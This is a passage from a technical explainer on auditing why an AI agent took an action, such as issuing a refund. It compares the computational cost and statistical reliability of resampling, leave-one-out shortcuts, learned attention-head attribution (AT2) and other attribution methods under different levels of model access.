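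With 200 runs per version, the standard error is 5 points, so an edit with a true effect of 10 points would pass a two-standard-error threshold only about half the time. Detecting it 80% of the time takes about 400 runs per version.

Testing many spans can also produce false positives. If none of the 40 spans had any effect, about two would still pass a two-standard-error threshold by chance. An auditor can reduce these errors by setting a stricter threshold or by retesting the apparent causes with new runs.

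The 40 edits can share one control group, and making that group larger than the others reduces the total number of runs. With 116 runs for each edit and 734 for the unedited prefix, the standard error of each comparison is still 5 points, but the total is about 5,400 runs instead of 8,200. However, if the control group's result is too high or too low by chance, the error will bias all 40 comparisons in the same direction.

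Even 200 runs are too few for rare actions. If the agent issues a refund on average once in 1,000 runs, a sample of 200 will contain no refunds 82% of the time, so scoring is the better choice for rare actions.

### Shortcuts for leave-one-out

AttriBoT combines several ways to approximate leave-one-out on a large model. The safest is to reuse the computations for the text before each deletion, which changes the results only by rounding error. In theory this makes leave-one-out twice as fast, and Liu, Kandpal and Raffel measured a speedup of about 1.6 times.

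The next shortcut, coarse-to-fine search, removes groups of spans first and then tests individual spans only in the most influential groups. In the invented case, we could split the spans into eight groups of five. Removing each group in turn takes 8 × 17,600 = 140,800 token evaluations. If we then keep the top two groups and discard the rest of the record, scoring the ten remaining spans takes another 5,100 + 10 × 4,600 = 51,100. The total of 191,900 is about a quarter of what leave-one-out takes without reuse.

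This works if a group's score is close to the sum of its members' scores. On questions about Wikipedia articles, Liu, Kandpal and Raffel found a correlation of 0.97 between the effect of removing a paragraph and the summed effects of removing its sentences. A few very influential paragraphs alone can produce a high correlation, so the result is weaker evidence about paragraphs with small effects.

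Repeated text is the search's main weakness. If two groups each contain a copy of the memory, the search may discard both. If it keeps one of the groups for another reason, the surviving copy looks decisive because the other copy is no longer in the shortened context. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel recommend removing duplicates first. That suits retrieved documents, but an agent's record repeats information because the agent and its tools passed it on, so deleting the repetitions would change the history under investigation. It makes more sense to treat all the copies as one span and remove them together.

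A smaller model can also score the large model's response after each deletion, replacing the large model in that step. For Llama 70B, scores from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model had a correlation of 0.94 with the large model's own and took roughly a ninth of the computation. Scores from a 1-billion-parameter model had a correlation of 0.88 and took roughly a seventieth of the computation. Substitutes from a different model family did somewhat worse.

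A safer method uses the substitute only to shortlist spans, then scores those spans with the large model. The ten spans that the 8-billion-parameter model ranked highest included 85% of the spans with unusually large effects on the large model. The other 15% were lost because the large model scores only the shortlist. Scoring all 40 spans with the small model and ten with the large one would take as much computation as about 141,000 token evaluations on the large model.

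Together, these shortcuts made leave-one-out more than 300 times faster and reduced agreement with human annotations on one set of questions by only 10%. Agreement with the large model's own scores fell more, so the 10% figure understates the loss for an auditor who wants to know what the model relied on. The contexts in these tests averaged about 1,200 to 4,100 tokens and came from question answering, not from agents.

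Qian and colleagues' search, which uses prefix gain to choose components and then scores their sentences, takes even less computation. If prefix gain selects one span of 20 sentences, at 25 tokens each, the drop scores take at most 20 × (475 + 100) = 11,500 token evaluations, because the model has already processed everything before the span and the method omits everything after it. The hold scores take 20 × (25 + 100) = 2,500. With the 24,000 for prefix gain, the total is at most 38,000, less than one saliency pass. Removing the record's 800 sentences one at a time from the full prefix would take about 16 million without reusing earlier computation. The saving depends on prefix gain selecting the right span, since the second stage can't correct that choice.

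### Learning which attention heads to trust

Attention weights cost almost nothing to obtain, but a simple average over all heads is unreliable. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, therefore learn how much to rely on each head. Their method, AT2, gives span $s$ the score

$$\sum_{\ell,h} \theta_{\ell h}\, A_{\ell h}(s),$$

where $A_{\ell h}(s)$ is the attention that head $h$ in layer $\ell$ pays to the span while the model writes the action, and $\theta_{\ell h}$ is that head's learned weight. To learn the weights, they block attention to random halves of the input and adjust $\theta$ until the scores predict the resulting changes in the response's probability.

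Training AT2 took 32 such removals on each of 2,000 examples, or about 64,000 forward passes, and has to be repeated for every model. If ContextCite needs 32 passes per action, it would use that many passes after explaining 2,000 actions of similar length. Leave-one-out with 40 spans would reach the same total after 1,600. AT2 could therefore suit a company that audits every action of one agent, but not someone investigating a single refund.

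After training, each attribution took less than half as long as a forward pass and about an eighth as long as a backward pass. A backward pass therefore took up to four times as long as a forward pass, so counting it as two forward passes may favour gradient methods. These times apply only if the software has kept the attention weights or the internal states. An auditor who has only a text log has to run the model over it first.

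AT2's scores were about as accurate as those from a separate linear model fitted to each response using many removals. This was also true on Phi-3.5-mini, where average attention did badly. Training AT2 on general instructions worked about as well as training it on the task itself. The tests covered summaries, question answering and written reasoning, but not tool calls.

AT2 loses some information in exchange for speed. Its target is an average over random half-removals, so, like ContextCite, it misses how spans depend on each other. It also uses only the attention from the action to each span. If the tool result's internal states already contain information from the memory, AT2 may attribute that information to the tool result.

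### What each kind of access allows

If an interface returns only text, an auditor can still edit the prefix, resample and count how often the model takes each action, provided the interface accepts changes to the agent's earlier turns and tool results. The auditor can't use integrated gradients or activation patching, or compute the probability of the recorded action directly. If the service also hides the model's reasoning, the auditor can't remove a sentence from the reasoning or hold it fixed while changing something else.

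This limited access can also make context ablation require a lot of computation. With 40 edits and one control, each run 200 times, the model generates 41 × 200 × 100 = 820,000 tokens, even if every run stops after one action. If the service rereads the prefix for every run, it also processes 160 million input tokens, six times the upper limit for activation patching in the first table. If it can generate all 200 continuations after reading each prefix once, the input falls to 800,000 tokens.

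An interface that also returns probabilities may allow all the methods that score a recorded action, depending on which probabilities it returns: prefix gain, leave-one-out, drop and hold, and ContextCite. Scoring the refund call requires the probability of each token in text that the auditor supplies. If the interface gives probabilities only for new tokens and their most likely alternatives, the auditor can sometimes still score the call by submitting the prefix with the call's first few tokens, reading off the probability of the next one, and repeating. This takes up to 100 requests for a 100-token call and fails if a recorded token isn't among those returned.

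A single request may be enough to study the choice of tool. At the first token where two tools' names differ, the difference between their log-probabilities equals the difference between their logits, because log-softmax subtracts the same amount from both logits. An auditor can therefore calculate the logit difference, the output measure recommended for patching, without seeing the logits. The service controls whether the auditor can reuse stored computations. Without them, prefix gain takes 414,000 token evaluations in the invented case instead of 24,000.

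An auditor who has the weights can use AT2 and every method in the first table if the hardware has enough memory. They can also keep a copy of the exact model that acted, whereas a company may change or withdraw a model that the auditor can only reach through an interface before the audit is finished.

When the acting model is closed, researchers can compute scores on an open substitute, as Liu and colleagues did with GPT-4.1's records, but those scores describe the substitute. A sensible compromise is to use the scores to choose a shortlist of spans, then test those spans on the acting model by resampling. Testing five spans instead of 40 reduces the number of runs from 8,200 to 1,200 and, if the service reprocesses the prefix on every run, reduces the input from 160 million tokens to 23.5 million. The shortlist may miss a span that mattered only to the acting model, so it is worth using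 some of the saved runs to test a few randomly chosen spans from the rest of the record.
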